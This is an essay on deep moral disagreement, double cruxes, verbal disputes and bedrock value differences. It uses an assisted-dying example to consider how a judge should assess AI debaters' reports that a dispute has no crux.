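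This view underrates argument, because a proof can teach people something they had never thought of, even if they already accepted every premise. It also doesn't help when there is no relevant fact to observe. In version 1, Ana and Ben could look together at how often patients come under pressure, but in version 2 they could visit a hospice, see the same suffering and still disagree about what doctors may do.

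Fogelin took his view of persuasion from *On Certainty*, where Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. Wittgenstein asks whether we could call them wrong without using our own practice as a base from which to attack theirs. He says he would give them reasons, but wonders how far those would go. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", he writes, giving the example of missionaries converting natives. To give someone a reason is to appeal to something they count as a reason, so when nothing of that kind is left, any further change of mind has to come about in another way.

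The remark does not settle whether this other way can be rational. Fogelin assumed that it can't, and the example of the missionaries favours his reading. Godden and Brenner (2010) are more hopeful. In *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, they discuss cases, mostly from Wittgenstein, in which what they call "rational persuasion" resolves deep disagreements. According to Wee, they compare an ordinary disagreement to one about the result of a measurement, and a deep disagreement to one about which system of measures to use. People who are won over learn to apply concepts in a new way and then recognise that this suits their own projects.

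Wee applies a similar idea to moral concepts. A policymaker who thinks of fairness as equal opportunity might come to accept affirmative action after a long study of oppression in her country and many conversations with its victims. Wee considers this rational because she comes to see that her old concept was inadequate, and because people often change their minds about ordinary policy questions in a similarly gradual way. But he also imagines a politician who favours affirmative action and comes to oppose it after repeated questioning by people who lose out from it. If both changes happened, the two would have swapped sides and still disagree. Each change might be rational, but Wee's account doesn't ensure that the two people will come to agree.

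### Suspending judgment

Feldman also thinks that people can resolve a disagreement without settling the question. On his account, a disagreement has a rational resolution if some set of arguments and evidence ought to bring both people to the same attitude. They don't have to actually reach it, since some people are too stubborn to agree and others agree only because they give in too easily.

Suppose two people disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955, and each finds an equally trustworthy reference book that supports their answer. Until they learn which book is wrong, both should suspend judgment, even if one of them has bet on the answer. Doing so resolves their disagreement, because they now have the same attitude, but leaves open the question of who won. Feldman thinks the same could happen with the moral standing of groups.

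Henderson objects that this kind of resolution is too weak to answer Fogelin. Drawing on the philosopher Isaac Levi, she considers two people, one certain of a claim *h* and the other certain of not-*h*. If both withdraw their claims, they agree only on "*h* or not-*h*", which is true whatever the facts are. They could also withdraw as soon as they learned that they disagreed, before either had offered an argument, so their withdrawal doesn't show that argument achieved anything. Henderson calls an argument productive if it increases the relevant common ground, and a resolution substantial if the parties reach common ground on every proposition important to the issue. She takes Fogelin to be asking whether argument can achieve a substantial resolution.

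Feldman answers that suspending judgment can still be progress, because people may learn that their view depended on a deeper principle without much support. But he acknowledges that governments have to adopt policies anyway. Suspending judgment may also favour one side in practice. If Ana, Ben and the legislature all suspended judgment and left the law alone, assisted dying would remain illegal, as Ben wants.

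### Whether the other person is a peer

Some philosophers think that disagreement is itself a reason to be less confident. An *epistemic peer* is someone who is as intelligent, informed and unbiased as you, and as likely to be right about the question. According to the *equal weight view*, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own and split the difference. If Ana is 90% confident that the law would be just and Ben is 20% confident, both should move to 55%.

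In *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution*, Matheson (2021) defends the view that peers who disagree should split the difference, and shows that it implies deep disagreements between peers are rationally resolvable. Splitting the difference gives both people the same degree of confidence, and the rule applies even to beliefs that are basic to someone's outlook.

The equal weight view is very demanding. If Cain is 99% confident that the Earth is more than a million years old and Abel is only 1% confident, then as peers they should both move to 50%. But Cain can object that he has no grounds for calling Abel a peer. He may grant that Abel is clever and honest, but to judge how often Abel is right about the distant past, he needs a list of correct answers. Cain gets his list from fossils and rocks, while Abel gets his from the Holy Book. Each does badly by the other's list, and if they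 set both methods aside, neither has a record by which to judge the other. The equal weight view applies only to people who have grounds to regard each other as peers, so it doesn't settle what Cain and Abel should do.

A defender of the view could reply that Cain has no independent record of his own reliability either, which might be a reason for him to be less sure. Henderson notes that Feldman gives some weight even to the opinions of people who aren't peers, but also allows that a person with strong enough evidence can keep a belief that a peer rejects. Others defend standing firm more generally. In *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, Barker suggests that people can have a kind of trust in how they form beliefs that makes it rational to keep those beliefs, even in a deep disagreement with a peer. Lougheed (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Deep Disagreements*, examines the argument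 that disagreement benefits inquiry and that people lose those benefits if they move towards each other's views.

Ana and Ben are better placed to judge each other than Cain and Abel are. They probably agree about many related cases, such as patients who refuse treatment, and each can see whether the other handles those cases well. They will find it harder to know whether good judgment there carries over to the one case that divides them. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Matheson's work, peers are harder to identify in everyday disagreements than in idealised ones, and people don't share all their information.

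### Convergence, suspended judgment and understanding

These philosophers use "resolve" for three outcomes that a judge would need to tell apart. Ana and Ben might *converge*, both supporting the law or both opposing it. They might both *suspend judgment*. Or they might keep their positions but come to *understand* their difference, so that each can state, in terms the other accepts, what the other treats as decisive.

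Any of these can happen without the others. Ben might come to support the law because he is tired of arguing, without learning why Ana supports it. Both might lose confidence as soon as they hear that a sensible person disagrees with them, without finding out what divides them. An exchange that makes their difference clear might leave both more certain.

Understanding a disagreement can be valuable even if neither side changes its mind. Henderson quotes Scott Aikin's view that progress in a deep disagreement often consists of identifying how the commitments on each side are connected. She also describes Manfred Kraus's interest in the ancient sophists' practice of deliberately setting opposing positions side by side. This can clarify the positions for an audience, such as the judge of an AI debate, even when the speakers have little in common.

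Anyone who rewards debaters has to specify which outcome earns the reward. If debaters are rewarded for convergence, they have a reason to produce agreement by any means that works, including the social pressure that Turner and Wright describe. If they are rewarded for suspended judgment, they have a reason to raise doubts about both sides, even in version 1, where a study could answer the question. A true bedrock report is meant only to produce understanding, so a judge who tested it by asking whether Ana and Ben now agree would wrongly count it as a failure.

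## Do moral disputes survive agreement on the facts?

A bedrock report about Ana and Ben is true only if they would still disagree after agreeing on every non-moral fact. Philosophers often assume that such disputes exist, usually citing abortion and euthanasia. Real disputes in which the parties agree on the facts are harder to find, because people who are far apart on a moral question usually disagree about facts as well.

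### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Discussions of this question usually start from Stevenson's (1963) distinction, in *Facts and Values*, between two senses of "disagreement". Two people disagree *in belief* when their beliefs can't both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged. Doctors who differ about the cause of an illness disagree in this way. Two people disagree *in attitude* when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that their attitudes can't both be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's as it is. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants can disagree in this way even when they know all the same things about both.

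Most moral arguments involve both disagreement about the facts and opposed attitudes. In Stevenson's main example, a union says that a company's workers ought to earn more, and the company says they ought not. They may disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits, but he thinks their opposed attitudes to a pay rise determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. The wage level of fifty years ago is irrelevant because learning it would be unlikely to change anyone's attitude now. If the company comes to favour the rise, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two sides still disagree about them. But if they agreed on every fact they had raised and still differed over the rise, neither would think the matter settled.

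Attitudes often depend on beliefs, so evidence often ends moral disputes. In an earlier paper, *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson explained why it might not, using the example of two people who argue about whether the state should pay a dole to the poor. One is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, so they could learn all the consequences of the dole and still disagree. Stevenson thought no rational method could then settle the question, though the sympathetic person might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other's temperament changed. He saw nothing shameful in such persuasion, since people's personalities grow through this kind of contact.

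The example is less clear than it looks, because someone moved by a description of poverty may have learned what poverty is like, which is arguably a non-moral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes a simpler case from Stevenson's 1944 book *Ethics and Language*. John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

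Stevenson held that two people could share all their beliefs, make no errors and still have different attitudes because of temperament, upbringing or social position. But he called this a logical possibility and declined to say how likely it was. He even saw some use in assuming, much as anyone searching for a crux does, that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, because people who expect this will keep looking for the beliefs that divide them.

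### Three different claims

Someone who says that a moral dispute survives agreement on the facts could mean any of the following:

- *People do disagree after agreeing on the facts.* This is a claim about actual people, with whatever biases and blind spots they have.
- *Ideally reflective people would still disagree.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope for.
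- *Neither party would then be mistaken.* This is a claim about whether the disputed question has a single right answer.

People could agree on all the facts and still disagree morally because one of them is protecting his own interests, or has never noticed that two of his principles conflict. More reflection might lead them to agree. Even if ideally reflective people still disagreed, one of them might be wrong and have no way to find out.

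A bedrock report does not say that the parties have thought carefully about their values, or that both of them are right.

### The search for a real case

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a real case of a moral dispute that survives agreement on the facts among the Hopi of Arizona, and published his study in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them on a string, which often injured or killed the birds, and adults did not object. Brandt asked whether the Hopi held some belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel little pain or are rewarded after death. He found none and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in a basic moral attitude.

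Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that cases like this are under-described. To show that two groups disagree fundamentally, a researcher must show that they are judging the same thing, and an outsider asking questions can miss what a practice means to the people who take part in it. A difference in circumstances can also be mistaken for a fundamental disagreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one society may accept polygamy and another condemn it because the same basic principle has different implications in different conditions.

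Her objection weakens Brandt's case, since failing to find an explanatory belief does not show that there is none. But the objection needs a limit, because if a critic can always ask for more description, no fieldwork could count as evidence of a fundamental disagreement, and the claim that all groups share basic values would be just as hard to support.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) turned to experimental evidence instead. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett wanted to explain why certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic white people in the American South than in the North. They proposed that the South has a *culture of honor*, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many of its early European settlers came from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation deterred livestock thieves.

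In one experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan walked down a corridor, where an accomplice of the researchers bumped into and insulted some of them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 42% in southerners who were not insulted. It rose by 33% in insulted northerners and 39% in the other northerners. Testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and by 4% to 6% in the other three groups. In a separate study, employers around the country received letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in public of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen cars. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern employers did, but not to the thief.

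Doris and Plakias argue that missing information probably doesn't explain this difference, because northerners and southerners know equally well what an insult is and what violence does. The employers' replies support this better than the hormone levels do, because a man can feel an insult strongly and still think it wrong to hit anyone. But neither experiment asked people to agree on a list of facts or to reflect on their views, so the results can't show that the difference would survive reflection. Doris and his colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is tentative. Realists such as David Brink count failing to examine one's moral beliefs systematically as a shortcoming, like bias or ignorance, and the participants may well not have examined theirs.

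Dan Demetriou's *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections to Cohen and Nisbett's view that honor norms exist to deter theft and attack. Demetriou thinks these norms regulate competition for prestige. His account makes honor norms differ more from liberal norms than Cohen and Nisbett's does, which helps Doris and Plakias in one respect. But he also finds honor principles morally plausible in some contexts, and takes this as a sign that there are several sound kinds of value.

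Other philosophers look for ideal conditions within philosophy itself, where utilitarians and Kantians have read one another's arguments for generations and still disagree about what makes an action right. Derek Parfit, however, argued that secular moral philosophy is young, so it is too early to conclude that moral philosophers will never agree. Philosophers also disagree about what good moral reflection consists of, and about whether emotion distorts it or belongs in it. Until they agree on what counts as a shortcoming in moral reflection, nobody can say with much confidence how many moral disagreements would remain if the shortcomings were removed.

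### Conflicts that have lasted

Philosophers who appeal to deep moral disagreement rarely describe an actual case. Kiš (2023), in *Does Deep Moral Disagreement Exist in Real Life?*, complains that they name a general topic, such as abortion or eating meat, and assume that some disputes about it qualify. On Kiš's definition, the parties must hold moral values or principles that are incompatible and have no common measure, and they must have no further way to settle the matter. A good example should also be a real event.

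William Tolhurst argued in 1987 that no moral belief, understood as a belief about objective facts, is justified if someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning could hold the opposite belief, even if no one does. Kiš replies that a realist like Parfit would not grant that this is possible. If moral claims are true or false, one party to every moral disagreement is mistaken, and on Kiš's reading of Parfit, some difference between the parties can always show who is more likely to be right. But the passage Kiš quotes says only that such differences "often" exist, and one party can be mistaken without anyone being able to tell which.

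Kiš draws actual cases from research on *intractable conflicts*, which are long, destructive and resistant to every attempt at resolution. One example is the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. Kiš cites Donald Ellis, who attributes its persistence to five features: it concerns morality and identity as well as material resources, one side has more power, each side is biased against the other, emotions are extreme, and the two sides tell incompatible stories about what happened. Not every intractable conflict is moral. Kiš also describes one between a hospital physician and a surgeon over how one of them did her job, which took 14 years of mediation to fade.

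Because some of these conflicts end, Kiš weakens the definition of a deep moral disagreement to one that nothing can settle now, though this may change. South Africa's National Party and the African National Congress made enough concessions to end apartheid in 1994, and Kiš suggests that their moral disagreement then became latent, meaning that it remained but they no longer acted on it.

These cases show that moral conflict can be real and lasting, and that people can stop fighting without agreeing. But they are poor evidence that a dispute would survive agreement on the facts. Ellis's list includes bias, one of the defects that Kiš's own account of deep moral disagreement excludes at the start. Parties who tell incompatible stories about what happened also haven't agreed on the facts.

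### Where the conversation breaks down

How conversation works may explain why people rarely get as far as agreeing on the facts. *Deep Moral Disagreements and Defective Contexts* (Björkholm 2025) uses a model from the philosophy of language in which speakers share a *common ground* of claims that everyone takes for granted, a list of things each person is expected to do (which can include norms such as trusting experts), and a set of questions they are trying to answer. When a question is too hard to answer directly, they can raise an auxiliary one. For example, someone trying to work out where Frida is might ask whether she works on Thursdays, which helps only if both speakers know that it is Thursday.

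A search for a double crux is a search for an especially useful auxiliary question. Björkholm argues that in a deep disagreement the common ground is so defective that new questions don't help, and that this can happen in three ways. The parties may disagree about the new question too, as when a vaccine sceptic and a supporter turn to whether vaccines are dangerous. One of them may reject what the question presupposes, as someone who doesn't believe in souls would if asked whether the soul of a fetus is sacred. Or they may agree on the answer, but it helps only one of them. For example, a sceptic can accept that most medical researchers recommend a vaccine without seeing this as a reason to take it.

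In version 2 of the assisted dying dispute, Ana and Ben are in the last of these positions. Ben would still oppose the law even if they agreed that pressure on patients is rare. But they understand each other well, so Björkholm's conclusion that the parties to a deep disagreement fail to communicate rationally seems too strong in their case. A growing number of unanswered questions is not a sign of a basic difference in values, since a dispute with several unsettled factual cruxes would also produce one.

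Björkholm considers a remedy called *conversational pretense*, in which one person accepts some of the other's premises for the sake of argument and reasons from them to a shared conclusion. She doubts it will help much. It may be deceptive, it may change one belief without changing the surrounding outlook, and it requires an understanding of that outlook that people in a deep disagreement may lack.

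Caprioglio Panizza (2025) argues in *Deep Moral Disagreement and Unthinkable Possibilities* that people can agree on most things and still be unable to resolve a moral dispute. Both sides of the abortion debate may value life and autonomy, and may agree about what counts as evidence, but still disagree about what to do. In the deep cases, each side demands something *unthinkable* to the other. Opponents of abortion can imagine a world where it is legal, but they can't see how anybody could rightly choose that world. For someone who holds that human life has absolute value from conception, even weighing the reasons for abortion would violate that value. Caprioglio Panizza treats such values as hinges, which rule out options before the argument begins.

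She thinks these disagreements are rare. Many people argue only about how late in pregnancy abortion should be legal, and one in five Americans doesn't regard abortion as a moral issue. Campaigners also use the word "unthinkable" for effect, and she concedes that no test can tell genuine cases from rhetorical ones. Many people say in surveys that no evidence would change their minds, but their saying so is not a substitute for such a test.

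Ana and Ben might not qualify, because Caprioglio Panizza requires both sides to find something unthinkable. Ben may find it unthinkable for a doctor to help end a life, but Ana already lives under the ban he wants to keep, and she may think the ban cruel without finding it unthinkable. If they only give different weight to suffering and to the protection of life, Caprioglio Panizza would call their disagreement ordinary, because they could in theory look for a shared principle to compare the weights. They might not find one, and a lasting difference in weights would still be a bedrock value difference, whether or not either of them found anything unthinkable.

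A third account starts from the effects of a disagreement on a society. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, list seven marks of what they call radical moral disagreement, by which they mean something broader than disagreement under ideal conditions:

- *Collision*: the parties need a common policy, and no policy can satisfy both.
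- *Intransigence*: the disagreement outlasts good conditions for resolving it, and often outlasts a law or vote as well.
- *Intensity*: it provokes strong emotions, often tied to people's identities.
- *Polarisation*: views move towards two opposed positions.
- *Censure*: one or both sides treat the other's view as illegitimate, and public discussion becomes difficult.
- *Social disruption*: the conflict spreads through communities and can turn violent.
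- *Contested epistemologies*: the parties distrust each other's evidence and sources.

A dispute need not have all seven, and most of them come in degrees. To illustrate them, Lyreskog and colleagues invent a country, Scismoria, whose people are bitterly divided over a traditional practice called Treginda. They never reveal what Treginda is. It might resemble euthanasia, or it might be as trivial as which end of an egg to break, the cause of a war in *Gulliver's Travels*. They suggest that even a dispute about eggs could be radical if people came to experience it as a struggle over who they are. In their conclusion, however, they add concern with morally serious questions to the list, which fits awkwardly with that suggestion.

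Most of these marks would help someone predict unrest but would not help a judge check a bedrock report. The egg dispute could have all seven marks and still end once people learned how it started. Ana and Ben could discuss assisted dying calmly and still have irreconcilable values. Contested epistemologies even count against a bedrock report, because people who distrust each other's evidence may have factual cruxes they haven't been able to examine together.

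### If the disagreement would survive reflection

Suppose Ana and Ben would still disagree however well informed and reflective they became. The implications would depend on what moral judgments are, and philosophers have several theories about that.

*Moral realists* hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. A realist can say that Ana or Ben is mistaken about the law even if neither could ever discover the mistake, or that this question has no determinate answer although many other moral questions do. Both replies have problems. Truths that nobody can discover have little appeal, even to realists. And if the question had no answer, we would expect careful people to notice this and become less confident, which Ana and Ben have not done. J. L. Mackie used moral diversity to argue against realism, claiming that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously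 and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could be true whether or not there are moral facts. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, argues that disagreement about right and wrong doesn't undermine realism. Dogramaci (2021) defends realism using theories of how thoughts get their content, and argues that on some of the most attractive of these, sceptics can't use moral disagreement to support their case.

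*Expressivists*, who built on Stevenson's work, think that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval. They can explain more easily than others why two people still disagree after agreeing on all the facts, because they don't have to suppose that either person has a false belief. On their view, Ana and Ben disagree because they want incompatible things from the law. Ana can still sincerely call Ben mistaken, and in doing so she takes a moral position, but she can't support this claim by pointing to a fact he has overlooked.

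If neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken, they have what philosophers call a *faultless disagreement*. This is easiest to make sense of if *relativism* is true, so that moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards. On a simple version, Ana is saying that her standards permit the law, and Ben is saying that his forbid it. Both are right, but then they no longer contradict each other. Some relativists reply that their attitudes still conflict, which is where Stevenson located the disagreement. Others hold that Ana affirms and Ben denies the same claim, and that its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Anyone who judges the dispute can then agree with at most one of them, but no set of standards is correct for everybody.

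*Value pluralists* think there are several genuine values, which can conflict and may have no common scale. On this view, Ana and Ben are each responding to something that matters, and each may also recognize what matters to the other. Pluralism is compatible with realism, and Demetriou offers it as the realist's best answer to cultures of honor. It fits Ana and Ben well if they differ only in the weight they give to suffering and to life. It is less clear how pluralism accounts for Ben's belief that the law would be *wrong*, since a pluralist who regards both weightings as reasonable seems to imply that passing the law is just a choice Ben wouldn't make.

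A debater can report that a dispute has reached bedrock without choosing between these theories, because all of them allow that two people might agree on the facts and still value different things. Saying that neither person is mistaken is a much stronger claim, and neither Brandt's fieldwork nor the honor experiments could support it.

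## In what ways can a dispute lack a crux?

A debater may fail to find a crux in a dispute because the parties have a bedrock difference in values, but there are several other possible explanations, and a judge should respond to them differently. The parties may disagree about what counts as evidence, or each may have many small reasons and no decisive one. They may have different cruxes, or one of them may have a crux and be unable to state it. They may also be using a word in different senses.

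### Different values and different evidence

Suppose two people agree about how much the mice in a drug trial will suffer and how many patients the drug will save. One supports the trial, and the other opposes it because she gives the suffering of mice far more weight. If this difference in values doesn't rest on any further disagreement, more research on mice won't resolve it, but they can still bargain, vote or look for a way to test the drug without mice.

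Now suppose they give animal suffering the same weight but disagree about whether these mice feel severe pain. He relies on brain measurements, while she has kept mice for years and trusts her own sense of when an animal is in distress over any scan. Either would switch sides if they changed their mind about the pain, so they have a double crux, but they can't use it because they don't accept the same evidence. In an extreme case, such a clash might stem from hinge commitments. More often, they can look for a test that both accept before seeing the result, such as whether the mice choose water containing a painkiller. If they can't agree on any test, a debater should report a clash over evidence. A bedrock report would be false, because the two value the same things.

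### Many small reasons

*Double Crux*, in CFAR's handbook, says that any given belief is likely to have at least one crux. One objection is that cruxes are unusual for hard questions, where a thoughtful person's view tends to depend on many considerations at once. Suppose Ana starts at even odds on whether the assisted dying law is right, then finds five independent reasons in its favour, each of which doubles the odds. Her odds are now 32 to 1, or about 97%. If one of the reasons turns out to count just as strongly against the law, the odds fall to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Three of the five would have to reverse like this before she opposed the law, so none of them is a crux. When both sides have views like this, they have a *diffuse disagreement*, spread over many small considerations, none of which would change a verdict alone.

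Another part of the objection is that asking what would change someone's mind draws attention to whether their confidence crosses 50%, even though a drop from 99% to 51% is a much larger change than one from 51% to 49%. It may also be a bad sign if someone's view of a hard question depends on one uncertain claim. Two people who settle that claim and then agree may both have given it too much weight. Rewarding debaters for finding a crux could encourage this mistake, because it gives them a reason to present one consideration as decisive.

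Simple arithmetic can expose some false cruxes. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that the law is right and 60% confident that pressure on patients would be rare, and she says she would certainly reject the law if pressure were common. These positions are inconsistent, because she thinks there is a 40% chance that pressure would be common, so she can be at most 60% confident in the law. Even if learning that pressure was common would only lower her confidence to 50%, her current confidence could be no higher than 80% (60% plus half of 40%).

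For diffuse disagreements, critics of double crux recommend a procedure that they have seen good philosophers use:

1. The two people notice that their confidence in some claim differs considerably.
2. Each offers the considerations that seem to them to count most strongly for or against it.
3. They rank these by how much discussing each one is likely to change someone's confidence. This depends on how far they disagree about it and how firmly they hold their views on it.
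4. They discuss the considerations in that order, and move on when the next one looks more promising.

The procedure doesn't require any consideration to be decisive, or to matter equally to both people. It also explains why some double cruxes are not worth discussing. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about euthanasia may know that their moral theories are a double crux, but neither expects to give up a whole theory in one conversation. They will do better to discuss beliefs they hold less firmly.

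*Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* describes a similar approach, in which people write down all the key considerations, check that the list is relevant and complete, and discuss them one at a time. It requires paper and a firm facilitator, because people jump between topics unless they trust that the group will get to their other concerns.

Defenders of double crux reply that many reasons can depend on one higher-level belief. Someone who thinks that a dropped object will accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared can cite textbooks, school experiments and the general reliability of physics. If they learned that they were on the moon, that evidence would still be good, but it would no longer apply. Ana's five reasons might likewise all depend on the belief that dying patients know what they want. If so, doubting that belief would weaken all five, and the calculation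 above would be wrong because it treated them as independent.

*A taxonomy of Cruxes* gives similar advice about *conjunctive* cruxes, where a person would change their mind only if several things turned out differently. For example, someone might become vegetarian only if the diet were healthy and reduced animal suffering. The paper describes cruxes with two parts as common and cruxes with ten as implausible, and suggests that a person who lists many parts has probably missed a more unified crux.

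This is sensible advice, but some disagreements will have no unifying belief. If Ana's five reasons really are independent, being wrong about any three would change her mind, so she has ten three-part cruxes. A debater that named one of them would be right, but the judge would learn little about why she supports the law.

The evidence on how often people find cruxes is thin and comes mostly from CFAR. In a workshop exercise of about 20 minutes, 49% of 124 participants said that they and their partner had found a double crux. But they had just been taught the technique and may have wanted it to work, so some of them probably settled for a claim that wasn't really a crux. Another estimate based on CFAR's experience is that a belief has a single dominant crux perhaps a third of the time and that a pair finds a strict double crux in about 5% of cases. That is well below the 10% to 25% at which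 one CFAR instructor has said he would lean towards giving up on the technique. He would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements. None of these figures is specific to moral disputes.

### Cruxes that don't match

Double cruxes are rarer than cruxes because two people can each have a crux without having the same one. Ana might oppose the law if she learned that pressure on patients was common. Ben might not care much about pressure, but would support the law if he learned that palliative care often fails to relieve severe suffering. Ana already believes this and doesn't regard it as decisive. A study of either question could then change only one person's mind.

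Such a dispute has no double crux, but facts could still end it. If pressure proved common, both would oppose the law if palliative care also proved effective, but they would swap sides if it often failed. A debater that searched only for double cruxes would miss these possibilities, and it would be wrong to report that the dispute had reached bedrock.

A crux can also work in only one direction. In an example from *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, a business owner will reject a project if it would bankrupt the company, but won't approve it just because the company would survive. Other claims would change someone's mind but are irrelevant because nobody believes them. For example, almost anyone who favours school uniforms would turn against them on learning that uniforms eat people. Sabien's definition excludes such claims by requiring the parties to disagree about a crux. A reward that also counted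 one person's crux would need another way to exclude them, or debaters could earn it by naming absurd claims.

### Cruxes nobody has stated

People don't always know what their views depend on. A man may accept every point about the harm climate change will do and still deny that anyone has a duty to cut emissions. He may be assuming that things are already so bad that only geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, could help, and he may never have mentioned this because it seemed too obvious to him. That assumption is a crux, even though the dispute looks like a difference in values.

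An Effective Altruism Forum entry created by Pablo describes the related idea of a *true rejection*, which is a person's actual reason for rejecting a view. People often raise other objections, and would still reject the view even if someone fully answered them. The handbook's *Double Crux* likewise says that someone whose stated reasons for a view fail may discover others they had never mentioned.

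Two questions from *A taxonomy of Cruxes* may help people examine their views. Asking "Why do I believe this?" can uncover the reasons behind a view, and asking "What could I find out that would change my mind?" can uncover a test of it. One workshop participant who thought that advertising destroys value said he would reconsider if beer commercials turned out not to. He chose beer commercials because they were the example he was most confident about, not because his view came from them, so being wrong there would make him doubt the rest.

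An unstated crux is especially easy to confuse with a bedrock value difference, because in both cases refuting a person's stated reasons may not change their position.

### When the dispute is about a word

Suppose Ana says that the assisted dying law would protect patients' dignity, and Ben says it would violate it. They may mean different things by "dignity". Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some word. Asking both people for a definition may not reveal this, because people often can't define the words they use. He therefore proposes a *method of elimination*, which would work like this for Ana and Ben:

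1. *Bar the word.* Neither of them may say "dignity", or an obvious relative such as "dignified".
2. *Look for a remaining disagreement.* They try to find a sentence without the word that they still disagree about, and not just because of its wording. It must also be part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree that the new sentence was true, or that it was false, they would also agree about the old one if they were reasonable.
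3. *Draw the conclusion.* If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can discuss that sentence instead. If the new sentence might itself be verbal, they repeat the method on its key word. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception that is important for ethics.

When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two numbered ones. Here, dignity-1 is what Ana means, control over how and when one dies, and dignity-2 is what Ben means, a worth that every person has, however ill or dependent. Ana and Ben can now agree that the law would give patients more dignity-1 and that dying patients have dignity-2. If they were arguing only about what dignity is, this would end their dispute.

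But Ben may add that the law would make ill people feel that others value their lives less, and Ana may doubt it. A survey of patients could test that claim, so the method has uncovered a factual disagreement, and possibly a double crux, that the word "dignity" had obscured.

Ana might insist that dignity-1 is what dignity *really* is. Chalmers replies that once people agree about all the other properties of the two things, the only question left is how people use the word, or should use it. Usually nothing else depends on the answer, but it does matter in law and for words such as "torture" that affect how people judge an act. If a constitution guaranteed "dignity", judges would have to decide what the word covers, and their decision could determine whether a law was struck down.

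### Why the method stops at "ought"

Ben may instead respond to the ban on "dignity" by saying that doctors ought never to help end a life. Ana disagrees, so they apply the method again and bar "ought" and every other moral word. Let ought-1 apply to whatever best relieves suffering and gives patients what they choose, and ought-2 to whatever complies with a ban on helping to end a life. They agree that doctors ought-1 to help some patients die and ought-2 not to. Without moral words, they can't state anything they still disagree about. Under the third step, their dispute would count as verbal, yet Ana still supports the law and Ben still opposes it.

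Chalmers reaches the same point with a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. He thinks they still disagree but have run out of words to express it. If people whose only moral word was "good" were barred from using it, they would still have their moral disagreements but could no longer state them, which is the exception in the third step.

David Chalmers calls a substantive dispute a *bedrock dispute* when there is no underlying dispute that people could state without the key word or its close relatives. The concept at issue is then a *bedrock concept*, so basic that nobody can clarify the dispute in simpler terms. His candidates include the concept of consciousness and the concept expressed by some moral uses of "ought".

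Chalmers warns against calling disputes "bedrock" too readily, because he thinks most are not plausibly bedrock. If two people agree on every other description of a vehicle and disagree only about whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word, and declaring "car" to be bedrock doesn't change that. Even for disputes about "ought", the bedrock classification is tentative, because someone may yet find an underlying disagreement. It also depends on a theory of ethics. Some moral subjectivists hold that when people agree on all the non-moral facts, any remaining moral dispute is verbal and depends on whose preferences they are talking about.

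Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that people who reach this point may still be talking past each other. He borrows an example from Chalmers in which humans count two apples on a table as two objects, while Martians count three because they include the pair. Each side might have its own primitive concept of existence and be unable to acquire the other's. New terminology would not end their dispute, but they would not really be disagreeing either. Cohnitz calls this a *deep conceptual disagreement*. Ana and Ben might have different basic concepts of "ought" in the same way. Unlike the humans and Martians, they want incompatible things from the legislature, so they disagree in attitude, in Stevenson's sense, whatever their words mean. It is therefore safer for a bedrock report to describe what each of them would choose, and why, than to rely on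 the word "ought".

A bedrock dispute in Chalmers's sense can also have a crux. Two people might disagree about whether mice are conscious because they disagree about how mice behave. An experiment on that behaviour could settle their dispute, even though neither can explain "conscious" in simpler terms. Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual bedrock, where people can't restate what is at issue, from a premise that nobody can argue for. When Ana and Ben reach "ought", they have found a word they can't replace, but they may still have arguments to offer each other, for example about patients who refuse treatment. Reaching "ought" is therefore not enough to justify a bedrock report.

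The signs in the table below are only hints, because a single dispute can have several of these causes at once.

| Why no crux turned up | Typical sign | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock value difference | Both positions stay the same however many facts the parties agree on | Describe the difference, then look for a compromise or take a vote |
| Clash over evidence | The parties agree on what would change their minds but not on how to find out | Look for a test that both accept in advance, or report the clash over evidence |
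| Diffuse disagreement | Losing one argument lowers a person's confidence a little but doesn't change their verdict | List and rank the considerations, and check whether they share an assumption |
| Cruxes that don't match | Each person can name a crux, but the other's view doesn't depend on it | Investigate each person's crux separately |
| Unstated crux | A person's stated reasons fail, their view stays the same, and they can't explain why | Keep asking what they are assuming, using concrete cases |
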